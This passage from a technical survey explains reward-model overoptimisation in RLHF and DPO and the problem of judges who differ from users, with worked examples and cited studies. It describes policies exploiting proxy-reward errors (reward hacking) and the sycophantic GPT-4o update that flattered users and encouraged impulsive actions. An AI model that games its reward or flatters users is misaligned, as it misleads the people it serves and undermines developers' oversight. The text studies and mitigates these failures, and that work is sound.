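The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and return to its starting value at d = 5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted later results up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10.

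The decline in the gold score helps identify the kind of error in the proxy score. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score would then favor quality and luck equally, so the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that there is some other kind of error. Errors concentrated in unusual responses, as in the flat example, would produce such a decline if those responses were bad.

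DPO has the same problem, even though it omits the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit to the KL divergence. Correcting for length during training changed the win rate at a given divergence but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

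More comparisons should let a policy move further from the reference before it overoptimises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more data did raise gold scores, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. They did not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward cannot exceed:

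σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If p is 1%, then log(1 + 2pM) is 3.0 for 1,000 comparisons, 5.3 for 10,000 and 7.6 for 100,000. Ten times as much data therefore justifies increasing the KL divergence by only about 2.3.

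Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Its form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, which is good evidence for the slow growth with data. The theory gives an upper limit on how much a policy can gain, but it doesn't predict how much the policy loses when K is too large for the data. It also treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, although a real reward model can learn about one response from another.

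### Explicit and implicit rewards

A reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar responses depends partly on how it calculates the reward. An explicit reward model, the kind RLHF uses, calculates it from a language model's internal representation of the response, while DPO's implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same preference data. They used three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy as how often each reward ranked the preferred response higher. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out data from the training dataset, and in more than 90% of those on other datasets. Across five settings with such a change of dataset, the implicit reward's accuracy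 fell by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Those datasets differ in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied the two separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. To change only the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback and had versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward did better in both tests.

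In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the gap to individual tokens. They work out how one training step on a chosen and a rejected response changes the reward of a third response that is not in the data, holding the internal representations fixed to simplify the analysis.

For an explicit reward, the change depends only on representations. The third response's reward rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Representations largely reflect meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the chosen response should also rise.

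For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the third response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two contexts multiplied by a coefficient. For a token in the chosen response, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same. It tends to be negative if they differ but each would be likely in the other's place, as "yes" and "certainly" might be. Raising the probability of "yes" at some point in a sentence leaves less for the alternatives, including synonyms, so training on one wording can lower the reward of another.

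In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues took prompts asking whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four chosen responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed. After training, both the explicit and the implicit reward ranked these perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Having so few training responses strongly encourages a model to rely on wording. Larger datasets produced smaller differences, as the table of average accuracies for six language models shows.

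| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Other maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

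The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward when the wording changed but the subject did not. It did better when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code, so explicit rewards are not always safer under shift. The token mechanism does not explain this second result, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found almost no gap on held-out data from the training dataset.

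Two other explanations look less likely. The first is that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must also generate good responses. But Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, and the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. The implicit reward was this accurate even though its underlying language model could not generate a single correct route. The second explanation is that subtracting the reference policy's log-probability distorts the score, but removing the reference did not close the gap.

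### Responses that the data leave out

The results on paraphrases are relevant to Pan and colleagues' theorem that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response outside the data. In their proof, they update the log ratio of policy to reference separately for each response, and a response outside the data gets an update of zero, but the updated probabilities must still add up to one.

Suppose judges compare responses A and B, and a third response, C, is not in the data. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. A training step raises A's log ratio by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, which gives 16.5%, 36.4% and 30%. These add up to 82.9%, so rescaling them to 100% raises C to 36.2%. If A had started at 60% and B at 10%, the same step would have lowered C to 22.2%. In both cases, the direction of C's change is unrelated to how good C is.

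A weaker claim still holds after normalisation. If neither C nor D is in the data, rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so the odds between them stay the same and training cannot favour the better one. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for single-token responses with fixed representations. The difference between the implicit rewards of two unseen tokens never changes, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50%.

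Even this weaker claim fails because the model's parameters are shared across responses, so training on some responses changes the implicit rewards of others. The implicit reward ranked only 2% of the unseen paraphrases correctly. It would have ranked about half correctly if training had not affected their relative rewards, so training must have changed them, mostly in the wrong direction. The effect can also be helpful. Song and colleagues show that when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, DPO may lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected ones and move it to better responses outside the data. For this to happen, the model's representation of responses must generalize correctly beyond the data. Otherwise, the probability can move to worse responses.

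The advice Pan and colleagues draw from the theorem is still sound. A developer who wants the policy to produce a certain kind of good response should include examples of it in the data, because the indirect effects are hard to predict.

### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people judge responses from the current policy. The data then covers the kinds of responses the policy now produces, but how the responses are paired matters. Only pairs with one overrated response and one ordinary one can correct the gap between the two kinds. In the flat example at β = 1, the optimised policy produces overrated responses 99.6% of the time. If a developer draws both responses of each pair from this policy, only 0.9% of the pairs contain one of each kind, less than half the 2% in the original data. If the developer instead pairs each response from the current policy with one from the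 reference, 98.6% of the pairs do.

Collecting comparisons partway through training also works. When overrated responses make up half of the policy's output, half of all pairs drawn from it will contain one overrated response and one that isn't. Either way, a developer may have to repeat the process, since a policy that stops exploiting one error can start exploiting another.

Sampling new responses helps less when no new preference judgements are collected. Lin and colleagues continued DPO training on new responses from the current model, using a reward model trained on the original data to label them. After one round of ordinary DPO, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit one. The procedure can improve a policy as long as the old reward is reasonably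 accurate on the new responses, but it cannot correct an error like the one in the flat example.

Pan and colleagues tried replacing only 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected responses came from the model itself. When the chosen responses were good, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, but the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. When the chosen responses were poor, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

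### Importance weights

A developer could keep the old comparisons and give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. The weight of a response is π(y|x)/μ(y|x), the same ratio that measures coverage. In the flat example at β = 1, each overrated response gets a weight of 99.6 and each ordinary one gets 0.0045. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 weighted responses are equivalent to about 101 drawn from the current policy.

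The problem is worse for pairs, because each pair's weight is the product of two such ratios. Among 10,000 original pairs, about one will contain two overrated responses, and it will carry about 99% of the total weight. That pair provides no information about how overrated responses compare with ordinary ones. Weighting therefore has the same problem as drawing both responses from the optimised policy, and it leaves far less data.

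If the reward model can fit the judges' preferences exactly, the comparison distribution does not matter, so weighting only adds noise. Weights are useful when the reward model cannot fit every pair and has to be more accurate on some than on others. Weighting cannot help with responses that never appear in the data.

### Pessimism under uncertainty

Developers can also train on a pessimistic reward, which is lowered wherever the data leave it uncertain. If the lowered reward never exceeds the true one, the policy cannot gain by exploiting overrated responses, and the term C(π̂)·ε drops out of the regret bound. The data then need to cover only the good policy the developer hopes to match. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that, under such a coverage condition, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic reward succeeds.

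Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Suppose five models all give ordinary responses a reward of 0, but give a rare kind of response, whose true reward is also 0, rewards of 10, 4, 2, 0 and −1. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the reference's output, a policy trained at β = 1 on the average reward of 3 will produce it 17% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a policy trained on the lowest reward.

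Using the lowest score from the five reward models fails when the models make the same mistake. If longer answers usually won in the training data, all five may overrate a very long answer by about 10, and the lowest score will be almost as wrong as the average. Using the lowest score also makes the policy avoid excellent responses that the reward models are uncertain about.

### A stronger KL penalty

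Raising β limits the damage from any error in the reward, even if the developer doesn't know where it is, but also limits the benefit from everything the reward gets right. The table repeats the flat example at several values of β and adds the effect on a response that really is better than another by 1.

| β | Share of overrated responses | Factor by which the better response's odds increase |
|---|---|---|
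| 1 | 99.6% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.65 |
| 5 | 7% | 1.22 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.11 |

At β = 5 the policy mostly avoids the error, but it also learns little from the correct part of the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty had much the same effect in their experiments as stopping training early. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

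A KL penalty relies on the reward being most accurate near the reference policy. That is reasonable if the judged responses came from that policy. If they came from other models, as in many public datasets, the reward may be inaccurate even for the reference policy's typical responses, and staying close to that policy offers little protection against reward errors.

For DPO, the penalty has to apply to responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues add a KL penalty calculated on fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' method of the same name. On a summarisation task, it had a higher win rate than DPO and its final policy was closer to the reference. Because the samples need no human judgements, they are easier to collect than fresh comparisons, but they cannot correct the implicit reward's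 mistakes.

Best-of-n sampling limits the density ratio directly. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so its probability can rise by a factor of at most n. In the flat example, best-of-16 returns an overrated response 15% of the time. But a small n may miss the good responses. Hanneke and colleagues show that if the reference produces a good response with probability γ, then (1/γ)·log(1/δ) samples are enough to include one with probability 1 − δ. If 5% of responses are good, 93 samples give a 99% chance of including one. If the reward model overrates 1% of responses, the same 93 samples have a 61% chance of including one of those, and best-of-n will pick it whenever its learned reward is the highest.

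## When the people sampled differ from the people served

A reward model can score responses exactly as its judges would and still suit users badly if they have different preferences. Suppose people in group A prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.9, and people in group B with probability 0.2. If 70% of a developer's judges come from group A, the judges pick response 1 in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of log(0.69/0.31), or +0.80, in its favour. But only 40% of the users belong to group A, so users would pick response 1 in 48% of comparisons, and a model fitted to their choices would give a difference of −0.08.

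The sign changes when A's share falls below three-sevenths, or about 43%. Neither more judgements from the same panel nor better coverage of responses would correct the developer's reward.

### What one reward means when people disagree

Nobody in the example has a reward difference of 0.80. Group A's choices correspond to +2.20 and group B's to −1.39. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person whom such a reward describes a "mythical" user. If both groups choose with the same temperature, the average difference over the users is 0.4 × 2.20 − 0.6 × 1.39, or +0.05, but the difference fitted to a perfectly representative panel is −0.08. That panel would therefore lead the developer to response 2, although response 1 is slightly better on average. The two figures differ because a choice probability can't exceed 1, so a strong preference adds less to the win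 rate than its size would suggest.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also points out that the Bradley–Terry model may fail to fit a population even when it fits every individual. Suppose half the users prefer response 1 to 2, and 2 to 3, each at odds of 9 to 1, and the other half are indifferent among all three. Across the population, response 1 beats 2 in 70% of comparisons, and 2 beats 3 in 70%. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 1 beats 3 in 84% of comparisons, but the true figure is 74%.

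When no scores fit the preference data, minimizing the training loss produces a compromise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, under "hidden context", the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives, and choosing the response with the highest count is a well-known voting rule.

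The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the response that wins more often overall must have the higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any response any score. The result determines the order of the rewards but not the distances between them.

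The Borda winner need not be the response with the highest average utility, even when users always pick the response they value more and the three possible pairs appear equally often.

| Response | Utility to 60% of users | Utility to the other 40% | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 70% | 1.55 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 20% | 0 |

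X has the highest average utility, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda rule can fail to select a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Here Y has the highest reward because everyone prefers Y to Z. The fitted rewards predict that X beats Y in 42% of comparisons, but it wins 60%. If the developer had left Z out of the data, X's reward would have been 0.41 higher than Y's.

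Y may not be the wrong choice, since 40% of users get almost nothing from X. But the developer never decided to favour the compromise candidate, and a different third response could have changed the winner.

Judges who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% who like X best falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate drops from 70% to 40%, Z's rises to 50%, and X wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges may have an incentive to misreport their preferences whenever developers pool their answers.

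The fitted order matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one (with a mild condition on its shape). Otherwise, even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response is better on average. Suppose half the judges value a response at 3 more than the alternative and half at 1 less, so it is better by 1 on average. If half instead valued it at 1 more and half at 3 less, it would be worse by 1. Judges who never err would split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm could tell the two apart from their comparisons.

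Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot trained on the preferences of mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the money lose a lot.

### How much average utility can be lost

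Judges who sometimes err reveal something about the strength of their preferences, and Gölz and colleagues study how much this helps. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which utility differences are multiplied by s, a measure of how decisive people are. (They write β for s, but it is the inverse of a temperature.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. If the distortion is 2, users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

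If each user gives one comparison, and there may be many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 1, users pick a response that is better by the full range 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. At s = 5, they pick it 99.3% of the time, and the limit is 2.53. The problem is worse when users are more decisive, because they choose almost the same way whether they care a little or a lot.

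In the proof, one valuable response is hidden among many ordinary ones. At s = 5, suppose 20% of users value that response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. It wins almost exactly half its comparisons with each of the others, which tie among themselves. The win rates therefore do not identify it, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08.

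RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, it amounts to the Borda rule, and its worst-case distortion is at least about s for large s, roughly twice the minimum. With a constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. Suppose s = 10 and there are three answers, popular, passable and niche. All but one user in 5,000 value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the remaining user values only the niche answer, at 1. The niche answer beats the popular one in 0.025% of comparisons, and the passable answer beats the popular one in 0.022%. If almost every comparison involves the popular answer, the niche answer therefore gets a higher reward than the passable one. If the reference policy also hardly ever produces the popular answer, the KL constraint keeps that answer rare, and RLHF favours the niche answer over the passable one, which has 500 times its average utility.

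This example requires a large mismatch between the comparison distribution and the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do when the two match. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat on average in direct comparisons. It achieves the minimum distortion for any reference policy and any KL limit. In the table above, NLHF without a KL limit would choose X.

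All these figures describe worst cases, so they don't show how much utility is lost with an ordinary dataset. The comparison with elections is also imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related outputs and changes as developers collect more data.

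### Who the raters are

For many datasets, nobody outside the project can check how the judges compare with the users. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in HH-RLHF, but the dataset's published records do not link each comparison to the person who made it.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected feedback that does make this link. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics they chose themselves. In the first turn, up to four models replied and the participant rated each reply. The dataset includes samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and Kirk and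 colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews white, Western and educated.

The ranking of models depended on who did the rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among participants in the United States, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Participants chose their own topics, which also affected the ranking. The models are long out of date, but the dependence on raters and topics comes from the method and could affect newer models just as much.

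Kirk and colleagues then simulated the choice a developer faces. They drew panels from the British and American samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited other people. Small panels were more likely to pick a worse model. In the American sample, panels of 100 men served the population less well than representative panels of 100. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole, but worse for non-white participants. No model suited a majority, since even the most popular one was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening replies.

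Even a representative sample of people can't show how much they disagree if they have to choose among similar responses. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was a model's default answer, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of participants' preferences.

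The 41% figure is based on two broad dimensions of value, and the main analysis excludes cases where people chose the default answer, so it may overstate how many people the models fail. The consequence for data collection is clearer. When models generated four responses independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four responses together, with diverse values, raised this to 60%.

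To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge and had it always favour one kind of value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of responses beat the originals only about as often as chance, while models fine-tuned on the diverse sets won about 70–90% of the time. They then used diverse sets to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly.

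### The GPT-4o update

Collecting feedback from the actual users does not guarantee a suitable reward either. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other changes. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive response.

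The cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more firmly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports training the same model with and without the thumbs signal, which would have measured its contribution. The case is good evidence that users can approve of a bad update, but weaker evidence that their feedback caused the sycophancy.

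Clicks could mislead in at least two ways. The people who click may not be typical users, and a user who enjoys an answer today may regret it next month. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which addresses the second problem.

### Reweighting the sample

A record's chance of entering the data may depend on the choice itself, as it would if satisfied users clicked more often than dissatisfied ones. The standard statistical correction, from Manski and Lerman's *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (1977), weights each record by the chosen option's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

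Suppose half of all users are satisfied with each of two replies, one agreeable and one candid. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 10% of the time, and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 2% of the time. For each reply, 83% of the clicks are then thumbs-up. If a survey of random users shows that only half are satisfied, weighting each thumbs-up by 0.6 and each thumbs-down by 3 corrects the error.

choicer's *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, the documentation for a statistical package, lists the conditions for this correction. The analyst needs the right choice model and the correct population shares, and among people who made the same choice, entry into the sample must not depend on anything else the choice depends on. Clicks could easily violate the last condition. If satisfied readers of the candid reply click only 2% of the time, the agreeable reply gets 83% thumbs-up and the candid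 one 50%. Weights based on the overall shares now leave the difference in log-odds at 1.61, exactly what it was before weighting, although users like the two replies equally.

An analyst can correct for the mix of judges with post-stratification, a related method that bases the weights on the judge's group instead of the choice. In the opening example, each judgement from group A gets a weight of 0.40/0.70, or 0.57, and each judgement from group B gets 0.60/0.30, or 2. The weighted share preferring response 1 is 48%, which matches the users. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 weighted judgements are as precise as 700 unweighted ones. If only 2% of the judges came from group B, each of their judgements would need a weight of 30, and 1,000 weighted judgements would be as precise as about 55 unweighted ones.

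If group B is absent from the sample, its weight would be 0.60/0, which is undefined, and there are no judgements to weight. The developer knows that group A prefers response 1 with probability 0.9 and makes up 40% of users, but B's probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall share of users who prefer response 1 could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 96%, and the reward difference anywhere from −0.58 to +3.18. More judgements from group A would not narrow this range, so even the sign of the reward difference would depend on an assumption about B.

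A group can also be missing without anyone noticing. A developer might recruit only online workers as judges, then weight them by age, gender and country to match the census. If people who never do online work have different preferences from online workers of the same age, gender and country, the weighted results will use the online workers' preferences in place of theirs.

Even correct weights produce only the reward that a representative panel would have given. In the opening example, that reward is −0.08, while the average utility difference is +0.05, and group A still gets a response it dislikes.

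### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Instead of giving each response a single score, a reward model can estimate how widely people's scores are spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the probability that a beats b is:

Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the probability is 76% when both standard deviations are 1 and 59% when both are 3. Another version divides the possible scores into categories and estimates a probability for each.

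They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which some judges compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion each judge used. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply) for which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher. The cautious versions score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

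| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

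Modelling the spread reduced the problem only when the researchers also made the score cautious. A cautious score suits jailbreaks, because a reply that some judges like and others find harmful is probably bad. But it would wrongly penalise the Pell Grant information, which also divides people because it is very valuable to a minority and a slight nuisance to everyone else.

A developer who knows which group each user belongs to can serve the groups differently. In the opening example, group A would get response 1 and group B would get response 2. This is harder when groups overlap. A young Brazilian woman, for example, belongs to at least three. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that learns one policy from a single comparison per person and applies to every listed group at once. With enough data, the method guarantees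 each group the same minimum distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method and 1.28 under NLHF.

The main term in the error bound for a group is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges from that group. Among 10,000 judges, a group with a 1% share contributes about 100 comparisons, and its bound is about seven times that of a group with a 50% share. The bound grows without limit as the share approaches zero, so treating groups separately can't help a group with no judges either.

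If a developer must give everyone the same policy, the remaining option is to change the voting rule. NLHF avoids RLHF's worst failures, but its guarantee depends on how well the sample represents the users. With the judges from the opening example and no KL limit, NLHF would always give response 1, even though that response would lose 52% of comparisons among the users.

### Choosing the target population

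Every correction so far requires a target population, and people disagree about which one to use. One natural choice is the product's users. OpenAI takes this view in its account of the sycophancy episode, saying that it builds its models for its users. But "the users" can mean several populations. In the opening example, 40% of users belong to group A. If they each send twice as many messages as members of group B, they account for 57% of messages. The reward difference between the responses is −0.08 when we count people and +0.41 when we count messages. Neither count includes people who might have used the product if it had suited them better.

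Others want a much wider population to have a say. Kirk and colleagues describe participation as a matter of justice and seek active input from people who know their own communities' needs. Even with wide participation, researchers must still decide how to weight the people they sample. Outside Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues aimed to represent each region of the world about equally, which gives a person in a less populous region more weight. OpenAI has also said that it is exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour.

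Weighting everyone equally may be wrong when some people know more about a harm or have more to lose from it. Kirk and colleagues raise the possibility that a person's authority to define harm depends on their position. This would favour giving low-income students extra weight on the Pell Grant question. But someone has to decide who counts as affected, and a developer could use that power to choose judges who agree with it.

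Personalisation, which fits answers to each user's own preferences, works well for tone, length and many questions of taste. It does not settle the dispute when an answer affects other people, such as a neighbour whom the user wants help deceiving. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single policy may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

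Another objection is that preferences should not be the target at all, because people can prefer things that are bad for them when they are short-sighted or lack information. Kirk and colleagues ask whether there should be limits on what counts as legitimate feedback. They also note that people may reach different conclusions when they deliberate in a group than when researchers question them one at a time. OpenAI accepts part of this objection in its response to the sycophancy episode, where it treats its own written principles as a check on what users reward.

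Much of the disagreement depends on who bears the consequences of an answer. If only the user does, there is a strong case for using the user's own considered preference, and the remaining problem is to measure it over a long enough period. If the answer affects others, a sample of users leaves out some of the people affected, however carefully the developer weights the users in it.
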